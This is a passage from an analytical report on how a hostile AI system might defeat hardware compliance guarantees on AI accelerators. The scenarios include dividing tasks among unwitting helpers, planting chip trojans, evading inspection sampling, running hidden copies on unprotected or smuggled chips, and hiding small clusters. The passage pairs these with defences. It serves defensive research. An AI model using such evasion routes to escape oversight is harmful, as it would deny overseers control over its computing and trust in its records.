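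The formula assumes that the helpers decide independently and that each knows there is something to report. An AI system that divides the work could undermine both assumptions. A workshop that assembles a circuit board, a courier who delivers it and a clerk who books a laboratory would each see an ordinary job, and only the people who opened the enclosure or examined the chip might suspect something was wrong. If three of the 20 helpers understood enough to worry, the probability of a report would fall to 14%.

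Helpers may not decide independently whether to report, because they may watch one another, share a loyalty or receive the same threat. Suppose everybody is too frightened to speak in half of all plots, and each helper is 10% likely to report in the other half. The average chance that a helper reports is still 5%, but the probability of at least one report falls from 64% to 44%. Keeping the helpers apart would make their decisions more independent, which should favour the defender, but it would also keep them from comparing what they have seen.

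| What the 20 helpers know and do | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| All understand the plot and decide independently, 5% each | 64% |
| All understand it, but in half of all plots nobody dares to speak | 44% |
| Only three understand it, 5% each | 14% |
| Only three understand it, but a reward raises their chance to 15% each | 39% |
| Ten understand it, 5% each | 40% |

The whistleblower rewards that Petrie and Aarne suggest would also make bribery riskier for an AI system, because an employee could collect the reward by handing over the offer as evidence. But a reward cannot motivate someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong. As the last two rows show, telling seven more helpers what they are involved in helps about as much as tripling the willingness to report among the three who already know. Manufacturers could print a warning and a phone number on each enclosure, and regulators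 could tell repair firms and chip laboratories what a protected accelerator looks like. People who handle the hardware would then be more likely to realize what they are part of, even if the job were split among many helpers, but those who only carry parcels or book rooms could still be kept unaware.

A technician's report also has to reach someone who can act on it. If the AI system is working against the owner, the report should go to the owner's security team. But if the system is directing the owner, the technician's manager may forward the complaint to the same system that issued the work order, so the technician needs a direct line to an outside inspector.

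## Could an AI system alter chips during design, manufacture or delivery?

A chip factory builds whatever is in the design file it receives. An AI system that could change the file would need no robot, ion beam or recruited technician, because the factory would do the physical work. The factory might repeat the change in every chip it made from that file, and the change would be in place before anyone sealed the secure enclosure.

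A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. In an accelerator with a compliance guarantee, a trojan might stop the guarantee processor from counting operations, or make it accept a forged licence. Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories from hostile AI first, and then GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains.

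### From the design file to the data centre

Once software has turned an accelerator's code into a layout, the design company sends the layout to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry prints the layout onto silicon wafers one layer at a time, using masks that work like stencils. A packaging company joins each finished accelerator to its memory, an assembler mounts it on a board, and a server maker ships the machine to a data centre.

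| Stage | Who could make a change | Chips that one change affects | Where AI already helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, suppliers of circuit blocks or design software, an AI coding agent | Every chip of that design | Writing and checking code, arranging circuits |
| Masks | Anyone who can alter the layout file on its way to the foundry or inside it | Every chip printed with those masks | Calculating the shapes on the mask |
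| Wafers | Process engineers, or whoever controls the machines' software | From one wafer (about 60 of the largest accelerators) to a whole production run | Sorting defects, adjusting machines |
| Package and board | Packaging companies, assemblers, suppliers of memory and other parts | One unit, a batch, or every unit if the board's design changes | Checking images for faults |
| Delivery and installation | Carriers, warehouse staff, customs officers, technicians | One server or one shipment | Planning stock and routes |

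An AI system has the easiest access to a chip during design. Google has used machine learning to arrange circuit blocks in several generations of its accelerators, and the main suppliers of design software sell tools that automatically search for better layouts. A tool that only positions blocks has little opportunity to insert a malicious change, but a coding agent has much more because it already has permission to edit the design. Its change would still have to get past engineers, simulations and formal checks.

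Language models also do some of the checking. The survey *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) describes SoCureLLM, a system that wrote 84 new security policies for large chip designs. But if the same model writes and reviews a design, the review provides little protection against that model.

An attacker outside the design company could tamper with the layout file. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who intercept the file, break into the foundry's storage or submission portal, or work at the foundry with access to intermediate files. Swapping one standard cell for another from the same library requires no unusual manufacturing step, so one person could do it alone. An AI system that broke into the portal could make the swap entirely in software.

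Changes at the design stage take a long time to reach a data centre. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a new feature to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. By then, the developer may have retired an AI system that planted a trojan in a design. A state can wait that long and keep a record of how to activate its trojan, but an AI system in that position would have to value what its successors could do with the chip and find a way to tell them how to activate the trojan.

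### Two trojans that are hard to find

Many trojans have a trigger, which keeps the malicious circuit inactive during testing, and a payload, which does the damage. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built one of this kind in *A2*, which Tegmark and Omohundro cite. They took the role of a foundry that receives a finished layout and cannot enlarge the chip or move anything on it. They inserted a trigger as small as one gate into the empty space of a small open-source processor. When an ordinary program deliberately produces an unusual pattern of activity, the trojan activates and gives that program full control of the processor.

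Yang and colleagues had the altered processor manufactured. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off. Measuring the chip's power use would not have revealed the attack. The processor drew between 6 and 24 milliwatts depending on the program, with a variation of about 3 microwatts, and they estimate the trigger uses at most half a microwatt.

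A similar trojan in the guarantee processor would be more useful to a chip's owner than one in the host processor, which the owner already controls. Anyone who knew the trigger might be able to switch off the rules.

The hardest part for an attacker at the foundry is working out which of the chip's wires and storage elements matter from its layout alone. AI agents can already do some of this reverse engineering on circuits of about 2,000 gates or cells, but Yang and colleagues describe the gate they added as one among 100,000. They expect a more complex processor to have more places to hide a trojan, but they did not test such a processor.

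Another kind of trojan adds no circuitry. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014, first published in 2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the dopants in existing transistors and left every wire and visible shape as it was. Ordinary optical inspection would not find the change, even with a trustworthy chip for comparison.

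One of their targets came from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* reports that the trojan could reduce the strength of the numbers from 128 bits to any level the attacker chose. The generator still passed its built-in self-test and a set of randomness tests from NIST, the American standards institute.

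Weak random numbers could undermine a licensing scheme. In Petrie's off-switch, each security block on a chip issues a random 128-bit challenge, and a licence is valid only for the challenge it answers. If the same trojan in every block reduced the randomness to 32 bits, there would be only about 4.3 billion possible challenges. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, as Petrie assumes in one calculation, 10,000 chips would receive 7.3 billion licences in a year. An owner who saved them all could then answer about 82% of possible challenges without permission. To defend against this, Petrie's design can combine several sources of randomness and include blocks that use a stored counter instead of random numbers.

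Dopant trojans are harder to see than A2 but easier to catch in testing. They can only modify existing circuits, so it is difficult to give them an elaborate trigger that would keep the fault hidden during tests. Inspectors can also find them with a microscope after stripping the chip down to its lowest contact layers, though Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

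### What language models add

Until recently, designing a trojan took an expert a lot of manual work. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to help a user identify a weakness in a design, find a suitable place for a trojan and write the malicious code. All the generated trojans were valid code and worked when triggered, and large-scale random simulation detected none of them.

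Random simulation is a weak test, though. If a trigger requires one particular 64-bit value, a simulator trying a billion random values a second would need about 585 years, on average, to find it. A reviewer who reads the code might notice an odd comparison with a 64-bit number much sooner.

Other systems improve their trojans by trial and error. *LATENT* (2025) describes an agent that inserts trojans into analog circuits and uses feedback to adjust the components and their positions. *TrojanGYM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model can adapt its trojans in response to a detector's results. Publishing a detector is therefore risky, because an attacker could privately test trojans against it until one got through.

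Defenders have similar tools. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models adapted to hardware code to detect trojans, classify them and identify the lines responsible. Its dataset contains more than 17,000 designs but covers only four major families of trojans, and an AI adversary could try a different kind. One advantage for defenders is that they can spend months checking a design before manufacture, and the attacker cannot change the trojan once the masks are made.

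A trojan can also be paired with a change to the model that runs on the chip. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between an image classifier and the accelerator it runs on. They altered up to three of the classifier's neurons to output unusually high values when an image contains a chosen mark, such as a small red square. A trojan in the chip detects those values and changes the classifier's answer.

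According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the simplest version misclassified every marked image in all four datasets when both halves of the backdoor were in place. Without the altered chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of them, so two tools that scan models for backdoors found nothing. The added circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip's area, but they raised power use by one to a few per cent in one of the three chip designs.

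Amgain and colleagues argue that hardware tests would miss the trojan, but they ran none. They designed the attack for specialised chips in small devices and left commercial GPUs out of scope. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that he expects the method to extend to language models on specialised accelerators, which his group is now studying.

This method would particularly suit an AI adversary, because the adversary may itself be the model running on the chip. If a rare pattern in the accelerator's data triggered a trojan in the guarantee processor, a model that could produce the pattern might be able to switch off the count at any time. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this. The AI system would have to influence both the chip's design and, years later, the behaviour of the model that runs on it.

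### Comparing chips with their design files

Inspectors can look for trojans by photographing a chip's circuits and comparing them with the design file. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this on chips from four generations, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer features). Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that they could not plant trojans in finished chips, so one of them altered the design files and the others looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

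The researchers prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand images of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared each standard cell with the design file. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images with a different method that compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections in each cell. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip.

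| Process | Puschner: found / missed / false alarms | Dorschel: found / missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 / 0 / 136 | 6 / 0 / 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 / 0 / 6 | 6 / 0 / over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 / 0 / 11 | 6 / 0 / 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 / 3 / 343 | 6 / 0 / 91 |

The perfect detection rate in the last column is misleading, because Puschner's team did not choose the hardest swaps. At 28 nanometres, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that have different functions but identical via patterns, even after they averaged out the noise in the images. In most of these pairs, one cell passes a signal on and the other inverts it. The researchers swapped two such cells on paper in a small open-source processor, which made every program run with the highest privileges. This trojan has no trigger, so a test that checked whether the processor refused forbidden requests would expose it. A version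 with a trigger would need more swaps.

A designer can prevent these swaps by avoiding the nine cell types in the five look-alike pairs. In the 28-nanometre processor, this added 0.013% to the area, 0.047% to the timing and 0.022% to the power.

Neither study tested the processes used for the best current accelerators, which are several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict, based on a single 28-nanometre chip, that cells will look even more alike as they shrink. But they expect their detection method to work on newer processes as long as the vias remain clearly visible. A designer could also check a new cell library for look-alikes without imaging a chip, if the foundry supplied the via positions.

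There is some evidence that electrical tests can detect trojans in chips made with a newer, 14-nanometre process. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports high accuracy and few false alarms from a method that temporarily ages the transistors and runs the chip faster than its rated speed. The test cases were cryptographic circuits and a simple microcontroller with known trojans, all far smaller circuits than an accelerator.

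The number of false alarms grows with the number of cells on a chip. Puschner's team had about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, an accelerator with five billion cells would produce about 1.7 million false alarms, and someone or something would have to check each one. A guarantee processor with a million cells would produce about 330, which a few people could review. This is a good reason to keep the guarantee processor small and to use a design like Petrie and Aarne's interlock, which does not depend on trusting the rest of the accelerator.

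Comparing a chip with its design file would not reveal a trojan that an AI coding agent had planted in the design itself, because the chip would match the file. Inspectors would have to find the trojan by checking the design.

### How many chips must inspectors destroy?

Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips contains a trojan and inspectors image *n* chips at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

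1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If an attacker has altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the attacker has altered only 0.01%, inspectors need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, destroying the smaller sample would cost $9 million and destroying the larger one $900 million.

Imaging can also miss a trojan. If inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *d*, the fraction *f* in the formula becomes *fd*.

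| Share of chips altered | Chips imaged | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 600 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 100% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100% | 95% |

The rows with 50% assume that inspectors miss trojans at random, for example because of dust on a chip. If they miss a trojan because the altered cell looks exactly like the original, they will miss it on every chip, and a larger sample will not help.

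A trojan in the masks is the easiest kind to find by inspecting a sample of chips, because every chip contains it and one good set of images could reveal it. An attacker could avoid this by using altered masks for only some of the wafers. But a second set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, and more people at the foundry would have to handle it. An AI system that had only changed a file probably could not arrange this without help.

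An attacker who knows which chips the inspectors will take can leave those chips unaltered. Inspectors should therefore choose the chips themselves, after manufacture, and keep the selection off any computer an AI adversary might be able to read. Rolling dice would be safer than using a random number generator on the owner's network.

Even knowing just the sample size helps an attacker. If inspectors take 300 chips from a production run of a million, an attacker who accepts a 5% risk of discovery can alter about 170. That could be plenty for an AI system to run one hidden copy of itself.

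Inspectors can sample fewer chips if they know where altered chips would be most useful. Suppose 100 altered chips from a run of a million all go to one data centre with 10,000 accelerators. They make up 0.01% of the run but 1% of the chips at that site. A random sample of 300 chips from the data centre would then have the same 95% chance of including at least one altered chip as a sample of 30,000 from the whole run.

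### Interception in delivery

Sampling is least useful against someone who tampers with a single server on its way to the customer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how American intelligence staff opened parcels of network equipment in transit, added surveillance devices and sent the parcels on. An attacker could do the same to a server, for example by fitting a device to the memory bus or replacing a board.

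An AI system that gained access to a carrier's or customer's software might change a server's delivery address or add a stop at a repair firm, and the driver would have no reason to object. Someone would still have to open the server and tamper with the hardware. But they could do so away from the data centre's guards and cameras, and a delay of a day or two might not seem unusual.

Attestation gives some protection, since a substitute accelerator would not have the original's secret key. But attestation would not necessarily reveal an extra device on the memory bus, as the TEE.fail attack showed. Customers would have to check each important server, for instance by comparing its weight and X-ray images with the manufacturer's records. A secure enclosure also helps, but only once it is closed. Petrie and Aarne note that a guarantee processor added after manufacture may therefore need extra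 supply-chain security.

If the guarantee processor is built into the accelerator chip, a thief cannot divert accelerators before the processor is added. An AI system might still look for chips made entirely outside the rules.

### What defenders can do

Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with procedures. The design company should sign the layout file so that the foundry can detect any change made in transit. Both companies should limit who can edit the file and keep a log of every edit. These measures are cheap and would stop an AI system that broke into the submission portal, unless it also obtained the signing key. They would not stop a coding agent with permission to edit the design, since the company would sign a file that already contained the agent's trojan.

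Publishing the guarantee processor's design, as Petrie and Aarne propose, would help in that case. Rival companies or states could each run their own AI auditors on the code, and a trojan would have to get past all of them. If the guarantee processor is built into an accelerator, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting it in a separate block, so the maker can publish the design of that block without the rest of the chip.

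Yang and colleagues point out that a public specification makes it easier for an attacker at the foundry to find the right wires. But this advantage is shrinking as AI systems get better at recovering a design from its layout. For a guarantee processor small enough to check thoroughly, publishing the specification probably helps defenders more than attackers.

Hiding the design from the foundry is less promising. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes most of the chip and a trusted one adds some of the wires, so the untrusted foundry can't easily tell what each gate does or where best to put a trojan. Yang and colleagues cite research that used knowledge of how layout software works to recover up to 96% of the missing wires. Splitting the chip at its lowest metal layer might stop A2, but they knew of no manufactured chip that had shown this was feasible.

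Yang and colleagues and Bhunia both recommend another option, which is to watch for misbehaviour after installation. A data centre could compare the guarantee processor's count of operations with separately measured electricity use. This comparison would miss a trojan that hid a few operations, but it should reveal one that hid a month of training. The electricity meter would have to come from a supplier that the attacker had not also compromised.

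Buying guarantee processors from several manufacturers, and perhaps having the processors vote, would force an attacker to compromise more than one. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but a separate guarantee processor could use an older process, which more foundries offer and inspectors can image more reliably. The protection would be much weaker if every manufacturer worked from the same design file or relied on the same AI system to write and check its code, because a single trojan could end up in all the processors.

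## Could an AI system use chips that carry no guarantee?

An AI system has little reason to alter or open a protected chip, or feed it false information, if it can get the same computing power more easily elsewhere. A chip without a guarantee will run a forbidden program just as it runs any other program. An AI system that wanted to run a hidden copy of itself or train a successor could therefore look for unprotected chips.

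In a 2024 online discussion, a commenter argued to Omohundro that a hostile AI system could act outside the infrastructure that people had secured. It could set up a hidden base, underground or even off the planet, and rely on machines that build more machines like themselves. The commenter accepted that this would take decent robots to start with. Omohundro agreed that the problem could be huge. The safe end state he has in mind requires every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the risk would be highest before that exists.

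The objection also limits how much a stronger guarantee can achieve. In the earlier inequality, breaking the guarantee on *N* chips cost the attacker *F* + *cN* + *pL*. Suppose that equivalent computing power is available elsewhere for a total cost of *A*, including the risk of getting caught. The attacker then has to pay only the smaller of the two:

min(*F* + *cN* + *pL*, *A*).

Once breaking the guarantee costs more than *A*, a better enclosure doesn't make computing power harder to get. A better enclosure still protects against forged records, because an AI system that wants its overseers to keep trusting a particular chip gains nothing from computing elsewhere.

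### Chips already installed

Nearly every accelerator now in use would count as unprotected, because the features in commercial use do not stop a chip from running a forbidden program. There are millions of data-centre accelerators.

The simplest way to use these chips is to rent them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would fit on a server with eight accelerators that have 192 gigabytes of memory each. If each accelerator cost $3 an hour to rent, the server would cost about $210,000 a year. An AI system would need that money and an account, perhaps opened by a contractor who did not know what it was for. It might instead break into somebody else's account, as criminals have long done to mine cryptocurrency.

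Training a large model this way is much harder. At the same price, the 16,000 accelerators in Meta's training run would cost about $62 million for 54 days, and few companies could supply that many without wanting to know who the customer was. Identity checks on cloud customers would therefore do more to prevent secret training than to stop one hidden copy from running. These checks could also start long before new hardware was ready.

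An AI system would also need its own weights. If the weights existed outside the data centre only in encrypted form, and only protected chips held the key, the system could not run on a rented server until it had stolen a readable copy. Protecting the weights is therefore worthwhile even while most of the world's chips carry no guarantee.

### Diverted and smuggled chips

The owner of a rented chip can switch it off. An AI system that wanted more control would need people to buy accelerators for it and install them somewhere private. This may not require smuggling, because data centres replace their accelerators every few years and some of the old ones are resold.

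Smuggling is still common enough that American prosecutors have brought several cases over NVIDIA chips sent to China, and Congress has considered requiring location checks. Nobody can reliably count the smuggled chips, since successful smugglers leave few records. But the total matters less when the adversary is an AI system than when it is a state. If only 0.01% of a million accelerators went missing, those 100 chips would be enough for a dozen eight-chip servers. At the $30,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, they would cost $3 million, or $240,000 for a single server's worth.

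Location checks would help against diversion if every chip had them. Huizenga's text covers only exports, so it would not apply to a buyer inside the United States. American rules also have limited influence over accelerators that Chinese companies such as Huawei design and sell. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global industry standards under which powerful hardware would run only code that proves its compliance, and those standards would have to cover the Chinese chips too.

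An AI system would need some continuing help to keep diverted chips running. Meta's run averaged almost nine interruptions a day across 16,000 accelerators. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100 would have one about every two and a half weeks. Restarting the software would fix some of these faults, but others would need a technician and spare parts. The technician would be one more person who knew where the cluster was, though not necessarily what it was for.

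### Building a new factory

Tegmark and Omohundro want chip factories to refuse to sell GPUs that lack provable safety checks. If every existing factory complied, an AI system could get new unprotected chips only by building its own factory or having someone build one for it.

An AI system would find it extremely difficult to make the most advanced chips itself. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and Samsung and Intel are its only close competitors. The chips' finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. A factory also needs hundreds of other precision tools, very pure chemicals and engineers who know how to make the process work. Such a factory costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build. The accelerators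 would also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

An AI system working alone could hardly buy all this without attracting attention. Self-replicating machines would avoid the purchases, but they would have to do the suppliers' work as well as the factory's, from polishing mirrors to purifying chemicals. Robots are a long way from this, since they still struggle to adapt to an ordinary room.

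An older manufacturing process would be easier to set up, because more companies sell the equipment and some of it is available second-hand. But the chips would be less energy-efficient, so a cluster with the same computing power would be larger and easier to find. A more plausible danger is an AI system that directs a state or company that already owns a chip factory. It would not need to hide construction or persuade ASML to sell it equipment, and it could leave the guarantee out of the next chip design.

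### How long would the transition last?

To estimate how long it would take to replace unprotected accelerators in the most advanced AI development, Petrie and Aarne add the one to four years needed to change the leading designs to the 2.7 to 3.9 years for which old chips stay useful at the frontier after a new generation's launch. The first range is rough, because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules, though some sources put major changes at three years. The total is

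1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst.

The end date of the transition depends on when manufacturers begin working on the change. If they had begun when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the transition would have ended between late 2028 and early 2033. If they begin in January 2027, it will end between September 2030 and late 2034. The estimate also depends on companies continuing to add computing power as fast as they have been. If growth slowed, perhaps because data centres ran short of electricity, old chips would stay competitive for longer.

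Petrie and Aarne also aimed to have flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose the date because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still use that equipment. Their goal concerns when protected chips become available, while the estimate includes the years needed to displace the old ones. Even if every new accelerator had a guarantee from January 2027, unprotected chips would stay useful at the frontier until at least late 2029.

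No accelerator manufacturer appears to have committed to the full design by late 2026. Changing the chips takes at least a year, so a built-in flexHEG will almost certainly miss the goal.

Adding protection to existing accelerators could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network controller or its management controller (which supervises the hardware), or plugging a guarantee processor into a spare expansion slot. A device in a slot might be able to read the accelerator's memory directly, but NVIDIA's Confidential Computing currently blocks this access, and a sophisticated attacker could falsify the data on its way to the device. Added hardware is also easier to detach than a circuit built into the chip.

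A firmware update would be faster still. It could add an expiring licence, and on chips that refuse older firmware (rollback protection), the owner could not remove the licence by reinstalling the previous version. The existing hardware would still offer only limited resistance to physical attack. All these methods also require someone to submit the chip for modification, which the holder of a hidden chip would not do.

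For an AI adversary, the transition could last much longer than 7.9 years. The estimate ends when old accelerators are no longer competitive at the frontier, but they can still run a model. Suppose the world has five million unprotected accelerators when protected ones take over, and half of those remaining leave service every three years. After nine years, 625,000 would be left, and it would take about 27 years for the number to fall to 10,000. Their share of the world's computing power would shrink much faster, because new chips would keep arriving. That would ease concerns about who trains the strongest model, but it would do little to prevent one hidden copy from running. Owners would have to register old chips, and eventually destroy them, to shorten this period much.

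### Less computing power for the same capability

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power, through better training methods, better data and smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. A cluster too small to train a particular model today may therefore be large enough in a few years, even with the same chips.

Meta's 16,000 accelerators working for 54 days supplied 864,000 chip-days. Suppose that the computing power needed for a model of the same ability halves every year. After *t* years, a developer willing to spend *D* days on training would need

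*N* = 864,000 × 2⁻ᵗ / *D*

accelerators of the same type.

| Years later | Chip-days needed | Accelerators for a 54-day run | Accelerators for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 864,000 | 16,000 | 2,367 |
| 2 | 216,000 | 4,000 | 592 |
| 4 | 54,000 | 1,000 | 148 |
| 6 | 13,500 | 250 | 37 |

The halving time is an assumption, and nobody knows how long such improvements will continue. The calculation also assumes that a small cluster uses its chips as efficiently as a large one. But even without those improvements, taking longer cuts the number of accelerators by 85%, and an AI system hiding from its operators might be willing to wait a year if it expected to remain undiscovered.

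More efficient training undermines any rule that applies only above a fixed size. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof for every program on "sufficiently powerful hardware", and regulators would have to keep lowering that threshold. Eventually the requirement could cover gaming computers, which hundreds of millions of people own and which carry no guarantee.

However, the developers of the most capable models can use the same improvements on far more chips. The table describes an old level of ability, and the leading models of late 2026 took much more computing power to train than Meta's did. A hidden cluster restricted to old accelerators would probably fall further behind each year. How reassuring that is depends on the danger. A weaker system might lose a contest with better-equipped defenders, but some harmful abilities remain dangerous even when somebody else has a stronger model.

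### Would anyone notice a hidden cluster?

People often reply that large computing sites are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity, cooling and specialised equipment. To test this, the table compares the sites' power use with that of homes. The calculation uses 1,200 watts per accelerator, plus 50% for cooling and other equipment, and an average of 1.2 kilowatts per home, roughly the American figure.

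| Accelerators | Accelerators alone | Whole site | Equivalent in homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | 14 kW | 12 |
| 100 | 120 kW | 180 kW | 150 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 1.8 MW | 1,500 |
| 16,000 | 19 MW | 29 MW | 24,000 |

The reply is convincing for a site with 16,000 accelerators. Such a site needs a substantial grid connection or its own power station, and it releases enough heat for thermal cameras to detect. Its owner would also have to buy transformers, cooling equipment and thousands of network cables. An intelligence agency looking for such sites would have a good chance of finding one, but might mistake it for an ordinary data centre.

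A cluster of 100 accelerators uses about as much electricity as one rapid charger for electric cars. It could fit in a small industrial building, where its electricity bill and heat would not look unusual. Eight accelerators would be even easier to hide. The reply is therefore strongest against secret training at the current frontier, and weakest against a single running copy or the small training runs that greater efficiency may make possible.

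Dividing a large cluster among many small buildings would also make it less visible. However, accelerators that train one model together must exchange a lot of data, and ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Separate copies of a finished model can work almost independently, so they are easier to spread out.

An AI system that directs a data centre's owner might not need a separate site for unprotected chips. Adding 100 unprotected accelerators to a building with 10,000 protected ones would raise the accelerators' total power use by only 1%, which a change in workload could easily hide. Inspectors would have to count all the machines in the building as well as check the guarantees on those the owner had declared.

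Omohundro proposed detecting hidden AI systems with a network of sensors that have provable limits on what they reveal. A sensor could watch a site and report only if it detected a specified sign of forbidden activity, so rival states might agree to host each other's devices. He thought this could support treaties against AI systems buried in the desert, but said he did not yet understand the dynamics well. To find a small cluster, the network would have to cover ordinary warehouses and offices, which far more people would object to. The sensors would also need protection against tampering, and an AI system that can act in the physical world could attack them in the same ways it could attack a guarantee processor.

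## Can a proof cover an attacker whose physical abilities are unknown?

Every estimate of an attack's cost depends on what the attacker can do, and nobody knows what a future AI system will manage with robots, hired people or a rented laboratory. A mathematical proof seems to avoid this problem because it can cover infinitely many attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware needs such proofs to extend to the physical device. A proof like this might rule out breaking the guarded chips, though it could not stop an AI system from computing on other chips.

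### The form of the theorem

A theorem about tamper resistance would look like this:

*For every attacker in class A, and every environment that meets conditions E, device D obeys rule S or stops working.*

*D* is a mathematical description of the device, and *S* might be the rule that the signing key never leaves the chip. The conditions *E* might cover temperature and supply voltage. Class *A* is an adversary model that lists the attacker's physical abilities.

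A sensor mesh shows how the proof could work. Suppose that parallel wires of width *w*, separated by gaps of width *g*, cover a chip, and that a monitoring circuit erases the key when a wire breaks. Wherever somebody drills a round hole through the wires, it severs at least one of them if its diameter is greater than

*g* + 2*w*.

If the wires and gaps are both 0.1 millimetres wide, any hole wider than 0.3 millimetres breaks a wire. If the circuit also checks every wire once a millisecond and takes another millisecond to erase the key, the key is gone within two milliseconds of the cut. If *A* contains only attackers who drill holes wider than 0.3 millimetres and need at least ten milliseconds after the first cut to reach the key, none of them can get it.

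The numbers are invented, but the proof is valid however intelligent the attacker is. A superintelligent attacker with a half-millimetre drill still fails. Whether the theorem applies to an AI system depends on what that system can physically do.

The theorem has to include "or stops working" because enough force can destroy any chip. But a chip that never worked would also satisfy the theorem, so designers also need to show that the device keeps running when nobody attacks it. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that self-destructing parts could give an attacker an easy way to disable hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

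### How a valid proof can fail to protect the chip

An attacker may have an ability that *A* leaves out. For example, a drill 0.05 millimetres wide could pass between two wires of the mesh. If the mesh covers only the front of the chip, an attacker could also work through the back, where the bare silicon lets them observe and disturb the circuits.

Human researchers have already acquired abilities that some published proofs exclude, so those proofs no longer cover every real attacker even though they contain no errors. An AI system might acquire such abilities faster. *Provable Security for Trustworthy Embedded Systems against Physical Attacks* (Hara and Nikova, 2026) reports on a March 2026 meeting of hardware security researchers, where Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute argued that many proofs of resistance to side-channel and fault attacks rest on assumptions that no longer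 hold. The proofs limit how many points in a circuit an attacker can probe during one tick of the chip's clock, or assume that the attacker cannot move the probes between ticks. Newer techniques, such as imaging a circuit with a laser, work without contact and in effect provide unlimited probes. Tajik also presented what he described as the first demonstration of indirectly halting the clock, which lets an attacker read the state of the whole circuit.

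The environment may also fail to meet *E*. The mesh protects nothing if its monitoring circuit stops in extreme cold while the key survives, so the theorem would have to assume a minimum temperature. An attacker can change the environment deliberately, although engineers usually assume that nobody will. An AI system that directs the chip's owner, or has broken into a data centre's cooling controls, may have some influence over temperature. Any condition that an attacker can change should count among the attacker's abilities, unless the device can check it and shut down in time.

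*E* can also be false when nobody is attacking. Some tamper detectors send radio waves through a computer's case and look for changes in the pattern that arrives, but a spinning fan changes the pattern too. A theorem that assumed nothing moved inside the case would therefore not apply to an air-cooled server. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes adding a surface with adjustable reflections, which made the detector less sensitive to fan movement and cut the radio bandwidth it needs from several gigahertz to as little as 20 megahertz.

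The device as built may also differ from *D*. For example, a printing fault could leave a half-millimetre gap in the mesh, and a hole made there would not cut a wire. Masking schemes, which split up secret values, have a similar weakness. At the March 2026 meeting, Takeshi Sugawara of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo pointed out that neighbouring parts of a circuit can influence each other and weaken a scheme even if its proof is valid. Quentin Meunier of Sorbonne University described a tool that reduces the difference between *D* and the device by checking every wire in a processor's hardware description for leaks. He compared the tool's predictions with power measurements from two real processors, which is a good test of *D* but cannot show that every later copy will match it.

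One partial remedy is a key that depends on the enclosure's physical properties, an approach that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring. But if the enclosure already had a hole when the manufacturer first measured it, the device would treat the hole as normal.

If the theorem is true, a breach requires at least one of these failures, so

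*P*(breach) ≤ *P*(attacker outside *A*) + *P*(*E* false) + *P*(device differs from *D*).

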